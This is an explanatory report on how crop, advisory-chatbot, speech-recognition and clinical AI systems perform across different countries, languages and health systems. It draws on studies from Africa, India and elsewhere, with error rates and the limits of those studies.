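In *Spatial Generalization of Satellite Image Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the average F1 score for crop mapping fell from 85 to 60 when models trained in one region were used in another, and the loss grew with the distance between regions. The regions included Austria and Denmark. *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification* (2025) reports consistently strong accuracy across countries for one set of satellite measurements, but warns that models trained on its data may not transfer to low-yielding farms in sub-Saharan Africa.

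Yield is harder to predict than crop type. *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?* (Adjei, 2026) used 6,404 maize yield records from Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. When the training and test data both included records from all five countries, the models explained 17–30% of the variance in yield. When Adjei trained them on four countries and tested them on the fifth, they did worse than simply guessing the overall average yield.

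Even the 30% is less impressive than it looks, because differences in average yield between countries account for about 27% of the variance by themselves. A model that learned only to recognise the country would have done nearly as well as the best one. Average yields ranged from 1,256 kg per hectare in Nigeria to 3,993 kg in Rwanda, though the Nigerian figures are regional estimates rather than measurements from individual fields, which may exaggerate the contrast.

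### Why the right advice depends on the place

A suitable dose of fertiliser depends on what the soil already contains and what the farmer grew there before. The planting date depends on when rain or irrigation water arrives, and the harvest date on how quickly the chosen variety matures. A pesticide that controls the pest may be unregistered or banned in the farmer's country. A farmer who mistakes a dose per hectare for a dose per acre will apply about two and a half times the intended amount.

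In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) found that basic farming principles, such as the balance of nutrients, hold across countries, but that pests, approved pesticides and planting calendars need local experts. Their example is rice pests, for which the advice in Bihar, a state in eastern India, differs substantially from the advice in western Kenya.

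Singh and colleagues illustrate specific advice with an answer to how much fertiliser a rice farmer in Bihar should apply per hectare. Extension officers in Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, gave a different answer to the same question in *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers' questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation* (Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito, 2024).

| | Bihar | Kano |
|---|---|---|
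| First application | 60 kg of urea, 21 days after transplanting | Four 50 kg bags of NPK |
| Second application | 60 kg of urea, 45 days after transplanting | Two 50 kg bags of urea |
| Total nitrogen | 55 kg | 76–86 kg |

NPK is a blend of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. The nitrogen totals are calculated from the nitrogen content of each product, which is 46% for urea and 15% or 20% for the blends the Kano officers recommended. A Kano farmer who followed the Bihar answer would apply about a third less nitrogen than the local officers advise, and no phosphorus or potassium. The Bihar example covers only urea, so a full plan for Bihar might add other fertilisers. A soil test could change either answer.

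A chatbot can handle this relationship shift only if it knows where the farmer is and also knows the local facts.

### Early tests of ChatGPT in Nigeria

*Large language models and agricultural extension services* (Tzachor and colleagues, *Nature Food*, 2023) was one of the first studies of chatbot advice to African farmers. The researchers asked ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, how to control fall armyworm, a maize pest, and how Nigerian farmers should grow cassava.

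Accounts of the results differ in tone. A university press release, *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), describes ambiguous pesticide advice and mistimed herbicide advice that would damage crops if followed. Jawoo Koo's article on the study for the agricultural research network CGIAR, *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, calls the weed-control answers "not technically inaccurate" but too generic, or too expensive for small farms. Neither account describes a farmer who followed the advice and lost a crop, so the food crises in the headline are hypothetical.

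Ibrahim and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison. They collected 32 questions from 107 rice farmers in Kano and put them to ChatGPT and to six extension officers. Four evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 5. ChatGPT averaged 3.8. The officers averaged 3.2, or 3.3 when they could consult their reference materials. The evaluators may have rewarded detail, since ChatGPT's answers averaged 335 words and the officers' averaged 10.

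ChatGPT did worst when the farmer needed a local number or date. For transplanted rice, it recommended 80–120 kg of seed per hectare, while the officers recommended 35–40 kg. A farmer who followed its advice would buy at least twice as much seed as necessary. For rice sown directly in the dry season, it recommended planting in November or December, but the local planting window ran from late January to mid-February. It also described financial support that was not available.

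Every question named Kano State, so a missing location did not cause the errors. The good average score hid these errors because most questions had answers that were less specific to Kano.

### Five services in Kenya and Bihar

In later services, the language model draws on a library of farming documents. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services, developed in Kenya and Bihar under the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), which the Gates Foundation funds. One is Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green, which has answered more than 1.5 million questions in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria.

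Farmers can reach the services by phone call, messaging app or dedicated app, depending on the service. In a typical voice call, software transcribes the question, translates it into English and identifies the crop. It then fetches a weather forecast if the question needs one and searches the library for relevant passages. The language model uses these to write an answer, and the software translates it and reads it aloud. Each step can fail, and speech recognition causes some errors. In Hindi, translation software sometimes confused a spelling of the word for unmilled rice with a word for money, so the model received the wrong question.

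A survey of more than 800 users found high satisfaction. The services' average net promoter score (the share of enthusiastic users minus the share of unenthusiastic ones) was 60, compared with benchmarks for digital farming services of 26 in Kenya and 40 in Bihar. But 30% of respondents had a degree or similar qualification, a far higher share than among small farmers generally, and a third said the information was not easy to understand. Of those who had not applied the advice, half said they lacked the money or supplies to do so.

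The project also tested several language models on 114 questions from agronomists and users in the two regions. Agronomists rated the answers very highly and found no significant differences between the models. However, Collis and colleagues report that it was hard to write non-trivial questions with a single answer that is correct in every context. A test limited to questions with such an answer would leave out many of the questions that models are most likely to get wrong in another country.

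Accuracy tests miss other reasons a service might fail. In *Beyond the model*, Kpodo (2026) argues that evaluators should look at the whole service and how an organisation runs it, including whether farmers with little schooling can understand and trust the advice.

### Teaching a model local facts

One way to make answers more local is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples. Singh and colleagues at Digital Green had experts correct answers to 11,966 questions from farmers in Bihar. They broke the corrected answers into single facts, such as one dose or one date, and used most of them to train the models, keeping 1,197 questions for testing.

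Before fine-tuning, answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, contained 26.2% of the facts the experts considered necessary, compared with 50.3% afterwards. The share of the model's statements that matched the experts' facts fell from 64.3% to 53.3%, although a statement missing from the experts' list isn't necessarily wrong. Agronomists who compared 308 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them preferred the fine-tuned model's answer 66% of the time.

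When the researchers expanded the training set to 62,000 examples, many of them machine-generated, the answers contained 23.6% of the necessary facts, a smaller share than before any fine-tuning.

On 200 questions about pesticides, the full system contradicted the experts about three times, compared with about six for the baseline models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Singh and colleagues tested the models only on Bihar's agriculture, and say that other regions need facts from their own experts. A model trained to give Bihar's planting dates might become more likely to give them to a farmer in Kenya, but the study did not check this.

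Another approach leaves the model's knowledge alone and changes which documents it reads. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, describe a system that favours documents from near the user. It ranks each passage by

score = (1 − α) × similarity to the question + α × 1 ÷ (1 + distance),

where α sets how much location counts. With α at 0.5, a local leaflet with a similarity of 0.70 and a distance of 0 scores 0.85. A foreign paper with a similarity of 0.90 and a scaled distance of 1 scores 0.70, so the leaflet ranks first even though the paper matches the question more closely.

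The system's F1 score on 160 questions was 0.82. F1 here ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.70 without documents. Fanuel and colleagues' own model scored 0.67 without documents and 0.62 with randomly chosen ones, so finding relevant documents helped.

The researchers did not compare the system with an ordinary search of the same library, so the results don't show whether favouring nearby documents helped. They also tested it only for North Carolina, and some of their sample questions, such as the best temperature for storing leafy greens, have much the same answer everywhere. Distance is also an imperfect guide to which advice applies, because two farms on either side of a border may share a climate but have different lists of legal pesticides.

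Both studies used models that OpenAI and others have since replaced. Newer models probably know more about farming, but they still need current local facts. Singh and colleagues note that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years.

### Wrong answers and lost crops

In several studies, expert graders found wrong answers, including doses and dates that could cost a farmer money. None of the chatbot studies described here measured a harvest, so they don't show how often bad advice has destroyed crops or good advice has saved them.

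At most, these studies ask farmers to estimate the effect on their harvests. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian service in which an extension officer checks the AI's draft before the farmer sees it. Most of the 36 farmers surveyed believed the service had helped them save most of their crop. They also said the officer's check made them trust the advice more. But farmers cannot easily tell what they would have harvested without the service.

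Supporters of these services can reply that many farmers have no adviser at all. Collis and colleagues cite ratios of fewer than one extension officer for every 750 farmers in India and every 1,000 in Kenya. An app that is right 65% of the time is an improvement for farmers who recognise a disease 12% or 23% of the time. The officers in Kano all rated ChatGPT's answers better than their own and said they would use it.

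The argument is weaker for advice on doses and dates. Farmers without an adviser still have their own experience and their neighbours', which may be more reliable than a planting date that is two months wrong. An officer who checks the answers could catch such errors, but officers are in short supply.

Only a comparison of harvests can show whether these benefits outweigh the errors. Researchers have run randomised trials of older digital services. Collis and colleagues cite evidence that Digital Green's instructional videos increased farmers' knowledge and use of new techniques, and that text messages had a modest effect at low cost. Those services delivered prepared messages, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its results could be better or worse. AIEP's partners are preparing evaluations of how their services affect yields and livelihoods.

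## Speech recognition for accents and languages it was not tested on

Farmers who phone advice services, doctors who dictate notes and migrants who take computer-marked English tests all depend on software that turns speech into text. On LibriSpeech, a standard test of English audiobook recordings, the leading recognisers get about 2% of words wrong. On English read aloud by speakers in 13 African countries, the same recognisers get more than 25% wrong. Newer models have almost closed this gap for some accents and languages, but not for many others.

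### From sound to text

A speech recogniser first measures how much energy a recording contains at each pitch from moment to moment. A neural network called an encoder then turns these measurements into numbers that represent the speech sounds. The simplest systems convert these numbers directly into letters. OpenAI's Whisper, which appears in most of the tests below, adds a second network, called a decoder, that writes the text piece by piece and uses the words written so far to help predict the next. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) also describes a newer design in which a large language model writes the text.

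Accent mainly affects the encoder's task. A New Zealander's "pen" can sound like an American's "pin", so the same sound stands for different words, which is a relationship shift. Often an accent is rare in the training recordings, which is an input shift that more varied recordings can correct.

A recogniser's decoder is more likely to output words that were common in its training text, so it may replace a local name, such as a Nigerian surname, with similar-sounding English words. Engineers also usually set a recogniser to one language, so when a speaker switches languages it may garble or drop words, such as the English words in a Hindi sentence.

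Background noise hides part of the sound, and a speech recogniser can fill the gap with words nobody said. Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, explain that an uncertain recogniser may repeat a word over and over or produce fluent text unrelated to the recording.

### What a word error rate hides

To score a recogniser, researchers compare its output with a careful human transcript. They count the words it substituted (S), dropped (D) and inserted (I), and divide by the number of words spoken (N):

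word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose a doctor says, "Um, please do not take more than eight units tonight", which is ten words. The software transcribes this as "Um, please do take more than eighty units of tonight". It drops "not", substitutes "eighty" for "eight" and inserts "of", so the word error rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

The measure gives every word the same weight, as three other transcripts of the same sentence show.

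| Error | Word error rate | Effect on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Drops "um" | 10% | None |
| Drops "not" | 10% | Reverses it |
| Writes "eighty" for "eight" | 10% | Multiplies the dose by ten |

The rate can also make a recogniser look worse than it is. Many words in Indian languages have several accepted spellings, especially words borrowed from English, and a strict comparison counts all but one as errors. The two large Indian tests described below accept any valid spelling.

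### English with Indian and African accents

For *Svarah*, Javed, Joshi and colleagues (2023) recorded 9.6 hours of English from 117 Indians with 19 native languages between them. The largest version of Whisper got 7.2% of their words wrong, compared with 2.7% on LibriSpeech. Wav2Vec2, an open model from Meta, made fewer errors than Whisper on LibriSpeech (1.8%) but got 24.9% of the words wrong on the Indian recordings. Its developers had trained it to transcribe using 960 hours of LibriSpeech, so its LibriSpeech score was an internal validation. Whisper had learned from 438,000 hours of varied English from the web.

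The main African collection began with *AfriSpeech-200* (Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues, 2023), which contains 200 hours of English from 2,463 speakers with 120 accents. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) combined part of it with other recordings and tested 19 systems. The table gives word error rates for six of them.

| System | LibriSpeech | African-accented read speech | Nigerian medical conversations | African names |
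|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 2.0% | 26.5% | 31.8% | 73.1% |
| Nvidia Parakeet (0.6B) | 1.7% | 30.2% | 29.4% | 65.6% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 1.7% | 26.5% | 130.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | not reported | 24.7% | 30.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not reported | 26.5% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Intron Sahara V2 | not reported | 11.8% | 18.1% | 12.4% |

Accent explains only part of the difference between the first two columns. Much of the African read speech is clinical text full of drug names and diagnoses, while LibriSpeech consists of clearly read books. Whisper's error rate was 16.0% on meeting recordings from a standard Western test set and 13.5% on a set of African conversations. Accent also matters more in some countries than others. Whisper got 16–17% of words wrong for speakers in Kenya and Uganda and about 27% in Nigeria and Ghana.

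Sahara, trained on African speech, made far fewer errors than the other systems. But Intron Health makes Sahara, employs everyone who wrote the paper, and assembled several of the test sets, so the recordings may resemble Sahara's training data. The paper's figures for Sahara V2 by country are also unreliable, because five of them repeat, in the same order, its figures for different types of speech. This is probably a copying error.

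Using a larger or newer model did not help much in these tests. Phi-4 is about nine times as large as Parakeet, but it did only slightly better on read speech and failed completely on medical conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash is newer than Whisper but was no more accurate on read speech.

The claim that new models have closed the gap is better supported for Indian English. In *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had error rates on clean audio of 7.2% for Indian speakers, 6.7% for Americans and 8.8% for Britons, differences well within the margin of error. With other voices in the background, the rates rose to 43%, 27% and 34%. The margins of error for these rates were around 10 percentage points, so the larger gap between Indians and Americans is plausible but not certain.

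### African and Indian languages

Two benchmarks tested recent models on unscripted speech in Indian and African languages. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 536 hours of phone conversations by 36,691 people in 15 languages. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested five systems on conversations, interviews and podcasts, and reported averages for 14 African languages. The table compares Google's Gemini 3 with Sarvam Audio, which was built for India, and with Sahara-v2, which was built for Africa. The Indian test used the larger Pro version of Gemini, and the African test used Flash.

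| Language | Gemini 3 | Regional system |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Bengali | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| Kannada | 19.9% | 16.3% |
| Malayalam | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| Maithili | 25.6% | 24.8% |
| Swahili | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Kinyarwanda | 16.5% | 6.6% |
| Yoruba | 29.6% | 27.1% |
| Sesotho | 34.6% | 19.5% |
| Igbo | 42.5% | 28.7% |

For Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, the best systems now make few enough errors for many everyday uses. Researchers often treat 20% as the highest usable error rate, and even the regional systems still exceed it in Maithili, Yoruba and Igbo. Buyers can't assume that every well-known product performs as well as the best systems. GPT-4o Transcribe got 33.9% of words wrong in the Hindi phone calls and 97.0% in the Malayalam ones.

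The African comparison may favour Sahara, which is again the researchers' own product. Awobade and colleagues looked for faulty recordings and transcripts by listening to the clips on which their best model had done unusually badly, and removed the faulty ones. Faulty clips on which only the other models did badly would have stayed in the test. Even so, Gemini did better than Sahara in four of the 14 languages.

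Among models that anyone can download, the languages in the training data affect accuracy more than model size does. Muchai and colleagues tested 52 such models on 39 African languages. The best had a median error rate of 32%. The eleven most accurate models all came from two Meta families trained on very many languages, and the twelfth got 96% of words wrong. Within one of those families, a model with 300 million parameters had an error rate of 40%, and one with 7 billion had an error rate of 34%.

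An average for a whole language can also hide large differences between places. Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Vimarsha*, mapped the errors of IndicConformer, an Indian open model, by district. In the southern state of Karnataka, the error rate was 18% in Hassan and 55% in Koppal, in the north, possibly because Urdu and Marathi have influenced the Kannada spoken there. People who move are especially disadvantaged. In the phone-call test, Gemini 3 Pro got 17.2% of words wrong for speakers of Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India, but error rates for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu were 55–65%.

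### What the benchmarks leave out

Most older tests use people reading sentences aloud in quiet rooms. *Vimarsha* compared recordings made under controlled conditions with clips from internet videos in the same languages. On the video clips, the error rate rose from 12.2% to 36.8% for Amazon's recogniser and from 35.8% to 89.0% for GPT-4o Transcribe. The researchers deliberately picked difficult clips, so ordinary videos would probably cause fewer errors. The researchers' institutions also built the three systems that did best.

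Another problem is that developers can tune their models to a published test set. Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues found that models with good scores on FLEURS, a widely used public test, often did much worse on the researchers' own phone recordings, most of which are kept private. But their test also leaves out some users, such as callers on bad lines, because they removed recordings with poor sound quality and included only people who had passed a language screening.

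Few tests measure whether a recogniser gets the important words right. Awobade and colleagues report that Sahara-v2, the best of their systems, had error rates of 20.3% on sentences containing numbers and 23.1% on sentences containing names. These rates count errors in every word of those sentences, so a bank that wants to take payment instructions by voice could not tell from them how often the software gets the amount wrong.

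### How much local training recovers

*WaxalNet* (2026) measured how fine-tuning on local recordings affected recognition of spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. Before fine-tuning, the best model that covered all 19 had an average error rate of 52.3%. After fine-tuning, the best model's rate was 31.5%. Fine-tuning lowered the error rate by 48.5 percentage points for Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, but did not lower it for Lingala, probably because the existing models had already learned from enough Lingala speech. Fine-tuned models small enough to run on local devices had error rates of 36–45%, which matters where internet connections are poor.

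Training on local recordings doesn't guarantee a usable system. For *Nufo* (2026), Keli, Sanogo and colleagues assembled 174 hours of speech in Ewe, a West African language with millions of speakers, and fine-tuned several models on it. The best model still got 38% of words wrong.

Adapting a recogniser to one group can also make it worse for another. In the *Svarah* tests, switching Google's recogniser from its American English setting to its Indian English setting reduced the error rate for Indian speakers from 30.0% to 20.7%, but raised it for native English speakers from 16.8% to 63.7%. The most accurate product may also differ between languages. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026), Google's recogniser was the most accurate for Hindi, with a word error rate of 16.2%, but its rate for Odia was 70.7%, compared with 35.1% for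 a Microsoft system.

### The Irish vet and the Australian visa

In 2017, Louise Kennedy, an Irish horse vet with two degrees, had been working in Australia for two years and wanted permanent residency. According to SBS's *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application*, she had 45 of the 60 points she needed for a skilled migrant visa. A "proficient" English result would add 10 points and a "superior" one 20, so she needed a superior result.

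Kennedy, a native speaker of English, took the Pearson Test of English Academic. Pearson was one of five companies licensed to test visa applicants and the only one that used voice recognition to mark speaking, The Irish Times reported in *Irish vet fails oral English test for Australian visa*. The software marks recordings of applicants reading text aloud, describing a picture and summarising a lecture. Kennedy needed 79 out of 90 for speaking and got 74.

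Pearson defended the result in The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers* (2017). Sasha Hampson, Pearson's head of English for Asia Pacific, said that 74 was well within the range for a native speaker, that the government required only 65, and that Kennedy must have needed the extra points for unrelated reasons. Pearson had trained the software on nearly 400,000 human-marked spoken answers from 10,000 candidates, who between them spoke more than 120 languages. Hampson argued that the software was free of human bias and that a candidate would get the same score in Beijing, Singapore or Delhi.

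That last argument doesn't show that the software is accurate, because software that marks an Irish accent too harshly will do so consistently in every city. People who take English tests are mostly learners, so the training group may have included few native speakers from Ireland, even though it sounds diverse. Kennedy's case alone can't show whether she lost the five points because of her accent. Someone would have to compare the software's marks for Irish speakers with those of human examiners.

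The immigration department said Irish citizens did not have to take the test, but the exemption earned no points. Pearson offered Kennedy a free second attempt in five weeks. She was expecting a baby in 12 weeks and feared that her current visa would run out, so she instead applied for a visa as the wife of an Australian, which cost $7,000, or $3,330 more than the skilled visa.

The New Daily also describes a nursing student from Singapore who had been an English-language radio newsreader there and had lived in Australia for 20 years. She scored 90 for listening and writing but 62 for speaking, eight points below what she needed to register as a nurse. In SBS's *Outsmarting the computer*, other applicants said they had passed by learning to outsmart the computer rather than by improving their English. If so, the score partly measured familiarity with the software. Pearson (2025) has since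 added human experts to the marking process, but their role is to detect copied answers.

### Speech tools in clinics and social work

Kumar and colleagues tested eight recognisers on 162 recordings of psychiatric interviews at an Indian teaching hospital. Staff had recorded 110 patients and seven doctors or therapists on mobile phones in working wards and consulting rooms.

| System | English | Hindi | Kannada |
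|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 18.5% | 35.0% |
| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | 34.3% | 39.0% | 54.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 46.8% | 71.7% | 98.6% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 74.6% | 85.6% | 94.9% |

Gemini was much better than the older systems, but it still got more than a third of Kannada words wrong. Most of Google Speech-to-Text's errors in Kannada were missing words, which a doctor would notice at once. Sarvam's recogniser inserted many words that nobody had said, and fluent invented sentences are harder to spot than missing words.

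Kumar and colleagues also analysed Sarvam's output by speaker and found a median error rate of 57% for patients and 50% for doctors. The error rate was 43% in interviews with patients who had no degree and 38% in interviews with graduates. Psychiatrists diagnose largely from what patients tell them, so errors in transcribing patients matter more than errors in transcribing doctors. The study did not document any case in which an error changed a patient's treatment.

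Evidence of injury comes mostly from American doctors' dictation. *Manual review required with speech recognition software*, published by AuntMinnie, describes a study of notes by nearly 150 doctors in which the software got more than 7 words in 100 wrong before anyone checked the text. A transcriptionist and then the doctor corrected most of the errors. *Speech recognition technology for EDs may increase malpractice risks* cites an analysis of 51,000 closed malpractice claims, nine of which involved harm to a patient from a dictation error by speech software. Many injuries never lead to a claim, so nine is a minimum. Doctors who dictate can correct the text from memory, but patients in a recorded interview may never see the transcript.

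ECRI's *Can we ensure medication safety with the use of speech recognition software* describes a widely told case in which a patient died after a note listed 80 units of insulin instead of 8, and attributes the note to speech recognition. Language Insight's *US transcription firm guilty of wrongful death* describes what appears to be the same case, but reports that an American hospital had sent the doctor's dictation to India for typing and that nobody reviewed the result. The death shows how dangerous one wrong number can be, but a typist rather than speech recognition software may have made the mistake.

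British social workers now use similar tools to record meetings with the people in their care. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with those people, but that unchecked errors could have serious consequences. Her organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, studied how the tools are used and warned of invented content in care records and possible bias against people with underrepresented accents. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that human checking is inconsistent, although social workers remain legally accountable for what the records contain.

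## General-purpose models used in different countries, clinics and classrooms

Speech recognisers and tuberculosis software each do one job, so testers can usually establish the correct output. A general-purpose language model answers questions on almost any subject, and many of those questions have more than one acceptable answer. Some researchers check whether a model agrees with local experts, while others count the errors in medical notes or follow what happens to patients and pupils. The choice of method strongly affects how good the model looks.

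### Watson for Oncology in Asia

Before today's language models existed, hospitals in several Asian countries used IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested treatments for cancer patients. According to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, Watson drew mainly on American treatment guidelines and the expertise of specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. It sorted the possible treatments for each patient into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

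Hospitals tested Watson by comparing its advice with the decisions of their own tumour boards, which are meetings of surgeons, cancer doctors and other specialists. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) counted a match if the board's choice was in either of Watson's first two groups. This standard is lenient because the board's choice could count as a match even when Watson ranked another treatment higher.

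*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects agreement rates from several countries.

| Cancer | India | Thailand, past cases | Thailand, new cases | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 96.4% | 93% | 87% | 96.9% |
| Breast | 93% | 70% | 72% | 79.0% |
| Colon | 81.0% | 90% | 95% | – |
| Rectal | 92.7% | 94% | 76% | – |
| Stomach | – | 82% | 71% | – |
| Cervical | – | 56% | 78% | – |

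Some of this variation is probably chance. The Thai study had 590 cases spread over nine cancers and two groups, or about 33 for each figure. Other studies were small too. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) included 65 Korean patients with advanced stomach cancer. With 65 patients, a measured rate of 80% could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

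But some of the disagreement between Watson and doctors came from differences between countries. Thai doctors often departed from Watson's recommendations because they followed regional guidelines, and in China the main reason was cost. Across 26 studies, agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%, and it was generally lower where patients had trouble getting the recommended treatments.

If Watson's first choice is a drug that the national insurance scheme does not cover, a board that knows the patient cannot pay will choose something cheaper. The study will record a disagreement even if the board thinks Watson's drug works better. This is a relationship shift, because the right answer for the same tumour depends on the health system.

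Overall agreement can also be high even when agreement is much lower for one group of patients. At Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, Watson and the board agreed on treatment for 91% of 250 patients with bowel cancer, but for only 72% of those with stage II rectal cancer, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*.

Watson's recommendation can match a board's and still be wrong, for example if both follow the same outdated guideline. When the recommendations differ, either may be wrong, or both may be reasonable. Only patients' outcomes can show whether a recommendation was right, and even those are hard to interpret. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, looked at how agreement related to prognosis in stomach cancer. But Watson's recommendations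 tended to differ from the boards' more often for older patients and those with advanced disease, who would probably do worse whatever treatment they received.

### Changing only the country or the language

Watson's advice often did not fit the country. Language models can have a different problem: naming a country can change their answer even when the medical facts are the same. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, tested this with the records of 284 adults from a district in Bangladesh, 112 of whom had early chronic kidney disease. They gave two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, nine facts about each person, including age group, diabetes and blood in the urine, and asked for a 1 if the person was ill or a 0 if healthy.

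The researchers kept the 156 people whom both models had classified correctly when the prompt named Bangladesh. Of these, 65 were ill and 91 were healthy. They then replaced Bangladesh with each of 25 other countries and changed nothing else.

| Country in the prompt | Ill people Qwen identified | Ill people Mistral identified |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, China, India or the United States | 65 (100%) | 65 (100%) |
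| Finland | 59 (90.8%) | 65 (100%) |
| France, Sri Lanka or Switzerland | 57 (87.7%) | 65 (100%) |
| Afghanistan | 51 (78.5%) | 65 (100%) |
| Norway | 50 (76.9%) | 65 (100%) |
| Iceland | 50 (76.9%) | 63 (96.9%) |

Qwen classified all 91 healthy people correctly, whichever country the prompt named. Mistral did too, except that it wrongly classified 20 of them as ill when the prompt named the United Arab Emirates.

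Qwen's answers did not follow how common kidney disease is in each country, which a doctor might reasonably take into account. The model missed more cases than at baseline for Tonga, Mauritius and the Maldives, where the disease is relatively common, as well as for Norway and Iceland, where it is less common.

The experiment shows that a country's name alone can change a diagnosis, but not that it makes the model less accurate overall. The researchers kept only cases that both models had first answered correctly, so every score started at 100% and could only fall. They excluded 128 people whom at least one model had misjudged. If the word "Norway" makes Qwen less likely to answer "ill", as a higher threshold would, it might also correct some false alarms among those 128 people, but the researchers could not count these gains.

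The significance tests have the same weakness. When answers can change in only one direction, six changed answers out of 65 are enough for statistical significance. Both models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may answer more consistently.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a crime, but much of the testing of these safeguards is in English. Government AI safety institutes from several countries jointly tested open models in ten languages. They found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, so good results in English do not guarantee the same protection in other languages. They also found that automated grading of the answers did not always match human reviewers' judgements.

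### Penda Health's clinics in Kenya

Written cases are also easier for a model than real ones. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that test questions usually give a complete history assembled by experts, whereas real patients may leave things out or be unable to explain what is wrong. Trials in working clinics avoid this problem.

The most extensive trials took place at Penda Health, a company with 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda had been adapting software to its clinics for years. From 2019, fixed reminders in its electronic records and other improvements helped raise adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90%. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, which sent a patient's notes to a language model and returned advice when the clinical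 officer asked for it.

Penda's staff checked 100 early cases and found no unsafe advice. In a larger audit, reported in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but in 115 cases (7.8%) the model recommended something actively harmful, most often an unsuitable medicine. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding no harmful advice in 100 cases would be less than one in a thousand, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

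Clinical officers did not reliably filter out the bad advice, and 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in their final notes. The tool also helped officers remove a risk from their own first draft in 118 cases. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* reports that follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

Penda rebuilt the tool before testing it further. The second version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Officers had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda's instructions to the model described diseases common in Kenya, the national guidelines and the clinics' own rules. In response to early feedback, the team stopped the tool from requesting tests the clinics did not offer. They also relaxed the rule for missing details in a patient's history, which had triggered too many red alerts.

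*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly chose half of the clinical officers at each clinic to use the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions for March and April 2025.

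| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Over the study, Penda made the tool faster, coached officers who ignored its alerts and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. A clinic elsewhere could buy the same model but would not get the coaching. Even at Penda, some officers still wanted the advice to reflect Kenyan guidelines and locally available drugs more closely.

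The reviewers saw only the notes, and the tool encouraged officers to write longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the record-keeping rather than the care. Reviewers often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

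*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial whose main measure was patients' health. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Six Kenyan family physicians judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because they came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

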